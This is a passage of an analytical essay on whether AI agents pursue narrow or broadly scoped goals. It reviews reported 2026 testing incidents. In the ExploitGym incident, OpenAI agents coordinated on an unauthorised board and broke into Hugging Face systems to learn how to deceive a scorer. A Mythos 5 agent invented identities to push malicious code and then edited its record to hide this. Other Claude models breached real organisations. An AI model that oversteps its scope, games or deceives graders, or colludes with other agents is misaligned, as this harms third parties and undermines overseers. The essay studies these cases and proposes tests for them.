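Ngo later made the case for the other side. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue that advanced AI systems will probably learn *broadly scoped* goals, which apply in a wide range of contexts. A goal is more broadly scoped if the agent still pursues it in extreme cases, when doing so badly sets back its other goals, or when it has only a small chance of affecting the result. The goal of owning one apple is narrow in what counts as success, but it could still be broadly scoped if the agent pursued it across a wide range of situations.

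Part of their argument is that an AI that performs well on unfamiliar tasks must have learned concepts that still work outside its training, and that its goals will probably be made of the same concepts. For example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model, to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French. People extend their goals in a similar way. Humans evolved to seek the approval of those around them, and some now seek it from millions of strangers on social media.

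The French example shows that a goal can carry over to new situations, but not that an AI will pursue it by new and drastic means. A model that had learned to do what people mean by their instructions would also follow them in French, and it would take "buy an apple" to rule out theft. An experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe is more worrying. An agent in a simple simulated world earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training but outnumbered boxes in the test, where the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. The agent didn't adapt to the new context, but it also had none of the common sense that Ngo's cup example relies on.

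Simplicity may also favour broad goals. Suppose a network could learn to want an apple by any means or an apple by ordinary means, and no drastic plan was ever available in training. Both goals then lead to the same behaviour and the same reward. If we treat training as inference from data $D$, which is only a rough analogy, then

$$\frac{P(\text{any means} \mid D)}{P(\text{ordinary means} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{any means})}{P(\text{ordinary means})}$$

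The training data don't favour either goal, so the result depends on which one the network was already more likely to learn. Ngo and colleagues suggest that networks may be more likely to learn goals with fewer restrictions, since "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English". By that reasoning, the network should be more likely to learn "an apple by any means". But a network that has learned from human text already has a concept of buying an apple that includes a shop and a payment, and leaving those out might be more complicated.

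### Does training on hard problems reward persistence?

Developers may also train AI systems directly on broad tasks, such as doing original research, running organisations or outcompeting rivals. Such training rewards agents that don't give up, and Barnett and Gillen claim that an AI which has overcome a hundred obstacles can probably overcome another.

Suppose a task presents 20 obstacles and an agent has a 10% chance of giving up at each one. If it overcomes every obstacle it attempts, it finishes $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of the time. With a 1% chance of giving up, it would finish about 82% of the time and earn the reward almost seven times as often. Someone who gives up and forgets about the cup would do badly in this kind of training. Unless developers include tasks where stopping is the right answer, an agent that gives up earns no reward, whether it stopped because the problem was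 hard or because the only remaining solution was outrageous.

Training can reward an agent for trying fifty ways to fix a bug and also for stopping when it reaches a file it has no permission to open. The agent could then learn to persist with bugs without learning to override people's restrictions. But it might learn to stop only when someone would notice if it didn't. Alexander raised the same problem with children, who might learn from punishment either not to steal or not to get caught stealing.

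Ngo and colleagues also argue that training could remove mistaken short-term goals but leave mistaken long-term ones in place. An AI that has learned a wrong goal and cares only about its current task will act on that goal and earn a low reward, so further training will change it. An AI that cares about the long term and knows it is in training has a reason to behave as its developers want until training ends, to keep its goal from being changed. An agent that wants only today's apple has little to gain from this strategy. The argument explains how a long-term goal might persist, but not how the AI came to have it.

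Yudkowsky argues that more intelligent agents should become more rational, in the sense of maximising expected utility, and that this is inconsistent with goals of restricted scope. His example is an agent with the over-verification problem. However, *AGI safety from first principles* points out that one can describe practically any behaviour as maximising some utility function. An agent that always abandons an errand when the only remaining means are outrageous can be consistent, so rationality alone doesn't make it take over a power station to finish the errand.

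The apple case has a limited role even in the argument for broad goals. Ngo and colleagues accept that survival helps a coffee-fetching AI only until it has fetched the coffee, and they focus on larger-scale goals with longer time horizons.

### Are people a good model?

Ngo's cup example depends on the assumption that thinking in general involves giving up on absurd errands, and Yudkowsky would probably answer that this is a feature of human thinking in particular. When Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed why most children learn a real aversion to stealing, Yudkowsky compared it to animals growing thicker fur in cold weather. These animals have a built-in mechanism for responding to cold, and a species without it would not grow thicker fur in the same weather. He thought that children likewise have innate machinery for acquiring morals, which AI training would not reproduce.

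He was talking about morality, but the same may be true of the sense that an errand has become absurd. A human who drops an errand may be saving energy or avoiding embarrassment, and an AI has no obvious need to do either. The best reply is that language models learn from an enormous record of human behaviour, and people who can't get a coffee nearly always go without. A model that predicts this text well must have learned that pattern, but it may not still act on it after developers have rewarded it for finishing hard tasks.

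Alexander also asked what would happen to an AI that earned rewards for achievements in Minecraft. It might become a "laser-like" consequentialist that pursued the next achievement on the list, or it might develop separate drives to find food, make tools and so on. Yudkowsky expected a specialised program to play very well, because further training would remove any tendency that interfered with the achievements. He thought even a general AI might turn out as its developers wanted if it was no smarter than a human, the training world was safe and exactly like the world where they used it, and the reward captured everything they cared about. In his view, no task that could save the world from other AIs meets these conditions. Buying apples comes much closer, so context-bound goals are a more plausible safeguard for errands than for pivotal acts.

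### Clean and messy goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed system has a distinct goal and a general ability to find ways to achieve it, so replacing the goal would redirect everything it does. The apple agent is as clean as possible, since it consists of $S$ and a search for the plan that makes $S = 1$ most likely. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, rules of thumb and drives, with no single part that holds the goal. Humans are messy in this way, but they can still achieve difficult goals, such as putting people on the Moon.

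If an AI is messy, "it wants an apple" summarises its usual behaviour, so it is a less reliable guide to what the AI will do in a strange situation. The AI's shopping habits might not lead it to interfere with power stations. But its other habits might, especially if they include getting past whatever blocks a task, so messiness alone doesn't make an AI safe.

Carlsmith also argues that a safe AI doesn't need long-term consequentialist motives. It could refuse to disable its off switch because it regards doing so as wrong, without calculating how the refusal will affect the next century. This makes it less important to specify a perfect goal before trusting the AI with a task, but the AI must still refuse when the task is important and it has a good argument for making an exception.

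Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a related objection in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks predictions of inevitable catastrophe mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. One of the argument's hidden assumptions is that AI models are "monomaniacally focused" on a single coherent goal and pursue it in a clean, consequentialist way. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers have found that models are far more psychologically complex than this. He doesn't rule out power-seeking, and he proposes what he considers a more moderate version of the risk.

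He may have in mind something like a programming AI that understands that seizing more computers would slightly improve its chance of finishing a piece of software, but keeps writing code instead. Training would have shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code exists.

Complexity is useful evidence that current models are not like the apple agent, but it doesn't show what their other motives are. Those motives produce restraint only if some of them count against disturbing the world. As the hard-task table showed, a concern strong enough to restrain a model on errands may be too weak to restrain it on harder work.

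One reply to Amodei is that an AI doesn't need a permanent goal to seek power, because it can work out in each new task that the same instrumental steps would help. Money would help it buy an apple on Monday and organise a conference on Tuesday, and it has to stay switched on for both. If an AI took drastic steps in only one task in a million, and people gave its copies ten million tasks a day, there would be about ten cases a day.

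This reply refutes the claim that an AI must have a single lifelong goal to be dangerous. It doesn't show that the AI will act on what it works out, which still depends on how much the extra chance of success matters to the AI. Separate tasks also give the AI less reason to save resources for later or to coordinate with other copies of itself. That protection weakens if the AI keeps memories between tasks, or if one task lasts for months.

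Some critics of Amodei's essay say that an AI without any tendency to seek power wouldn't be capable enough to do the work people want. They add that even if someone built a capable and restrained AI, someone else could build a stronger one without the restraint. The first claim seems too strong, since an AI can write useful code without trying to take over anything. The second may well be true, but it is about what reckless developers might choose to build, not what training produces by default.

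### What would count as evidence?

Ordinary good behaviour is weak evidence of which kind of goal an agent has, because an agent with either kind would buy the apple normally while that worked. A better test would be to block the ordinary routes one at a time and watch what the agent does. An agent with a context-bound goal should stop or ask for help as the remaining plans become strange, even when one of them would work, whereas an agent that applies one goal everywhere should switch to whichever plan is most likely to succeed.

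Testers would also have to check that the agent knew about the drastic plan and could carry it out, since otherwise not using the plan may not show restraint. To check what it knew, they could ask the same model, in a separate session, to list every way of getting the apple. Comparing models of increasing ability would also help. If drastic behaviour becomes more common as models get better at planning, even though developers train against it just as carefully, then the earlier models probably behaved less drastically because they were worse at planning.

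Researchers could test for a fixed goal by applying the blender test across unrelated tasks. An AI that hid money while buying fruit, editing a report and booking a train, when the money helped with none of these, would probably have some further goal. If it took extra resources only when they helped with the current task, the rediscovery account would fit better. If it behaved well only when it believed people were watching, that would suggest a goal extending beyond the test, though it might simply have learned to avoid punishment.

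Evidence from inside the network could help with this last ambiguity. Ngo and colleagues describe work that identified neurons in a game-playing AI that responded to important events, such as an opponent taking its flag. Such a neuron shows that the network represents an outcome, but not that it has that outcome as a goal. A stronger test would be to change one internal representation and see whether the AI's plans in many unrelated tasks shifted towards the same new end. That would support the clean picture, while a change in only a few habits would support the messy one.

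## What have AI systems done when given narrow tasks?

In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally tested what some AI agents would do when they couldn't reach their goals in the ordinary way. It was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well an AI can break into software. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit one specified flaw in one program and retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the exercises are unintentionally impossible, because the specified flaw doesn't let anyone in.

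The permitted scope was as narrow as the goal. Agents could attack only the target, had to use the specified flaw, and were supposed to work alone without internet access. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They used about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that one agent had set up an unauthorised message board and about 1,200 agents used it. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

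According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, took login details and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards off.

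OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents but has not published the exact number. If there were 20,000, 6% used the message board and 3.5% took part in the attack, and both percentages would be lower if there were more. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Whether an agent attacked Hugging Face depended heavily on whether it had come into contact with other agents on the board.

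### Why might an agent leave its scope?

The apple agent would go out of bounds because it concludes that doing so makes success more likely. A trained AI might instead do so out of a habit that its training rewarded, whether or not the habit helps with the present task. It might also be mistaken about what it is allowed to touch, or its instructions might not make clear what its operators would object to. Each cause has a different remedy, and changing one feature of a test at a time would help to tell the causes apart.

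| Possible cause | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning from the task | Make the task solvable by permitted means | The agent stays in scope |
| A habit rewarded in training | Make the out-of-scope act useless for the task | The agent does it anyway |
| A mistaken view of the scope | Show the agent that the target is real and belongs to someone else | The agent stops |
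| Unclear orders | Forbid the act even if the task then fails | The agent stops |

One incident can have several causes. For example, an agent that learned in training to look for unusual ways to complete a task may then reason carefully about which ones would help.

### What did the agents want from Hugging Face?

Within hours of the message board's creation, the agents using it worked out how to produce the right flags without exploiting the specified flaws. They would have passed if they had submitted these flags, because OpenAI's scoring didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag without exploiting the specified flaw. They spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive this scorer, and hoped that records stored at Hugging Face would show how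 it worked.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or private records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
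| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or records. OpenAI gives a simpler account, that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers online. The two accounts overlap, since most agents had both motives. Wijk and colleagues say the motives were often hard to tell apart, and they had no time to check the AI's classifications carefully. Still, their account, unlike OpenAI's, explains why agents would search even though many were already confident that their exercise was impossible and so had little reason to expect a genuine solution to exist.

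OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks, while the company's technical report calls them a by-product of trying to solve those tasks. Both descriptions fit because the flag was a proxy for skill at exploiting a flaw, and the agents pursued a passing score in ways that no longer showed that skill, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

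This resembles the over-verification problem that Bostrom described with paperclips. The agents already had something that would have earned full marks, but they attacked another company to become surer that it would count. One agent did weigh whether further action was worth the risk. It had prepared to tamper with the scoring of its own run, but it removed the preparations shortly before submitting because it estimated that tampering would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin the run in more than 20%. Since it held back because of the risk to its own task, its restraint is little evidence of how much it cared about staying in scope.

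The impossible exercises seem to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on the board were among these. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

(ExploitGym's creators put the share of impossible exercises higher, at 30–40%. Both estimates could be right if models sometimes got credit on an impossible exercise by obtaining the flag another way.)

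The hard-task table showed the pattern one would expect from instrumental reasoning. But agents also work longer on hard exercises, and OpenAI found that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to end up on the message board. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how long an agent had to come across the board, rather than how badly it needed help.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

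Many of these agents risked losing their own flags to help other agents get theirs, which an agent that wanted only its own flag would not do. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own runs, so that the others could learn how the scorer or the target programs worked. One volunteer got permission only on the condition that it accept "permadeath".

Continued operation is usually near the top of any list of convergent instrumental goals, yet these agents readily gave it up. This partly fits the theory, since staying switched on is of no further use to an agent that can no longer achieve its goal. Most of the volunteers described in the investigation believed that they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag in the wrong way. One reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero".

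Having nothing to lose explains why an agent wouldn't mind crashing, but not why it would take the trouble to do so for someone else's benefit. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective". One with a very large allowance left was reluctant to end its run early, but agreed after others urged it on. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them, and joined in hoping to find something interesting to share.

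The goal of passing one exercise doesn't explain this behaviour. The agents may have adopted a broader goal, such as passing scores for everyone on the board. It is at least as plausible that the message board triggered a learned tendency to cooperate where nobody wanted cooperation.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI's models can use an official tool to divide a job among several copies and exchange results. In May 2026, during training, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note asking whether another agent had it. Other agents began to leave notes too. The research model that led the July attack had trained during this period.

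OpenAI also found cases where training had rewarded an agent for exceeding the limits of its task. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. Another had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, although the site offered no way to set one. It took control of the computer, changed the time and was also rewarded. An agent that had reported either task as impossible would presumably have earned nothing. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings in this way more and more often.

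This bears on the worry that training an AI to finish hard tasks would also teach it to get past restrictions. Here, training rewarded an agent for getting past them. But the increase in this behavior during training doesn't by itself show that habit was the cause. Agents also become more capable as they train, and a more capable agent would find more ways past restrictions even if it reasoned afresh about each task. Comparing the model with one trained the same way but without the mistaken rewards would help settle the question.

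Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover this. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to check after such incidents whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

### Did the agents know they were out of scope?

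In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI's models might not have thought of their actions as hacking or even cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read support his claim about malice, but not the suggestion that the agents didn't know the attack was outside their assignment. One agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues scanned a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts for this question and found no agent that thought the attack was part of its assignment.

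A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another continued the attack but decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for consent to email a real researcher and request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the third agent complied. These agents seem to have had some limits on means, but they applied them unevenly. They accepted breaking into a company but not sending a polite email from a hijacked computer. This looks more like a messy collection of habits than either a single goal pursued by every means or a context-bound goal that an agent drops when ordinary methods run out.

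A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that did. These counts are uncertain because Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule this out.

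The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 look much more like mistakes about scope. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which one of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking challenge broadly similar to those in ExploitGym. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and reports that a misunderstanding with Irregular, a testing company, had left the exercise connected to the internet. According to BTW Media, the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of it.

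If a model believes such an instruction, attacking the server it finds is just doing the exercise. Nothing about instrumental convergence is needed to explain it, and the same actions would have been harmless if the instruction had been true. A mistake can still be careless, however. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation and then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely in the real world. It should now think there is about a 17% chance that its target is real:

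$$\frac{0.01 \times 20}{0.01 \times 20 + 0.99} \approx 0.17$$

Simulation is still the more likely explanation, but a one-in-six chance of breaking into a real company is a good reason to stop and ask. A model whose goal is to finish the exercise, and which gives little weight to the company, has a reason to carry on. That goal may also bias the model towards overestimating the evidence for a simulation.

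Something like this may have happened with Mythos 5. In a September 2026 reassessment, Anthropic described the model's reasoning during the incident as biased. The company looked for the cause in the model's training but could not identify a single one. It found that biased reasoning had become less common across its released models over time, and suspects that changes to training were responsible. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. An honest mistake therefore doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did, though it may explain more of the other two incidents.

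### Real websites and imaginary people

According to its *Incident Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. The agents were meant to solve it inside a simulated network, but had internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

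In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of lasting real-world harm.

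iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes from the agent's reasoning. It had concluded that it was probably in 2026 and that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was "genuinely real". Yet it apparently took the developers on the site to be part of the exercise. It is hard to say whether this was a sincere error, since the belief was also a convenient one that let the agent carry on. AISI says that its analysis gives a mixed picture and that it can't yet tell when the agent understood it was acting in the real world.

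### What had the agents been told?

Nobody had explicitly told AISI's agents what they mustn't do on the internet. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists this among five factors that may have contributed. AISI adds that it hadn't previously been clear that a model trained to behave well would need such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope.

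Unclear orders are unlikely to explain all of this. Someone hired to test a network's security would know not to invent people and deceive a volunteer programmer, even if their contract didn't forbid it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found the same kind of gap in contracts, where the people doing the work supply the missing rules. AISI also found that, in some runs, agents behaved this way even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. The faulty prompt can't explain those runs, and neither can the theory that an agent turns to drastic means only when the permitted ones fail.

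Unclear instructions explain smaller cases better. A user asked Claude Sonnet to collect wood in Minecraft without saying which wood, and lost part of a house as a result. Unclear instructions can also make an agent look as if it wants to survive. Suppose someone asks an agent to solve ten problems and mentions that its computer will switch off after the sixth. If the agent prevents the shutdown, it may value its own survival, or it may have concluded that the person most wanted the problems finished. Telling it that the shutdown takes priority would help test this. If it then lets the computer switch off, it had probably misjudged which instruction mattered more, although it might also want to continue but want to obey more.

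The Hugging Face agents had clearer instructions, which told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Many of them discussed this rule at length and then tried to get around it. Even so, developers' instructions seem to make a large difference. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the surrounding software of OpenAI's public products and their instructions, which encourage it to stay within bounds.

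That finding is preliminary, and it comes from a company with an interest in reassuring its customers. The comparison also changed the instructions and the software together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from clearer orders. If the finding holds up, it is evidence against the idea that the model pursues its task by every available means regardless of what anyone tells it. The same model's concern for staying in bounds would be strong enough in one setting but not in the other.

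### How many runs stayed in scope?

Most of the runs in these tests passed without any known incident of this kind.

| Test | Total | Known incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | At least tens of thousands of agents | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | A few per cent at most |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 runs | 9 runs | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 runs | 1 run | 3% |
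| AISI, five other models | 44 runs | 0 runs | 0% |
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 runs | 3 incidents | About 1 in 47,000 |

These rates aren't directly comparable. The ExploitGym figure counts only attacks on Hugging Face, but more agents tried to cheat. Anthropic's figure is probably low as a measure of how its models behave, because its review covered every run where a model might have been able to get online, and a model that didn't get online couldn't breach a real organisation. AISI's samples are small, so zero incidents in 44 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, even if the five models were all alike. The 10 runs also weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

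All three organisations were testing how well their agents could hack. OpenAI and AISI had switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full abilities, and OpenAI gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow. These conditions are very different from those of an agent buying groceries with its safeguards on. OpenAI offers customers a second model that reviews risky actions, and in the company's preliminary tests it would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

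The evidence fits poorly with a suspicion Pinsent Masons mentions, that the incidents were a stunt to show how powerful the developers' new tools are. AISI has no model to sell, Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved, and Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, although they accepted free use of its models for their analysis.

Because of the test conditions, the incidents are a poor guide to how often ordinary products misbehave, but they are still relevant to the argument about narrow goals. That argument concerns what an agent would do if it could think of drastic means, could carry them out and cared too little about the damage. Switching off the filters and allowing more time helped to meet the first two conditions. The agents' reasoning provides evidence about the third. For most of those that reached the message board, concern for Hugging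 Face was too weak to outweigh whatever led them to take part.

Anthropic has since added a capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. An agent passes if it stays in scope and stops without finishing. A failure alone doesn't show why the agent went out of scope, but testers can rerun the exercise with a permitted solution, a clearer prohibition or better evidence that the outside systems are real, and see which change keeps the agent in scope.
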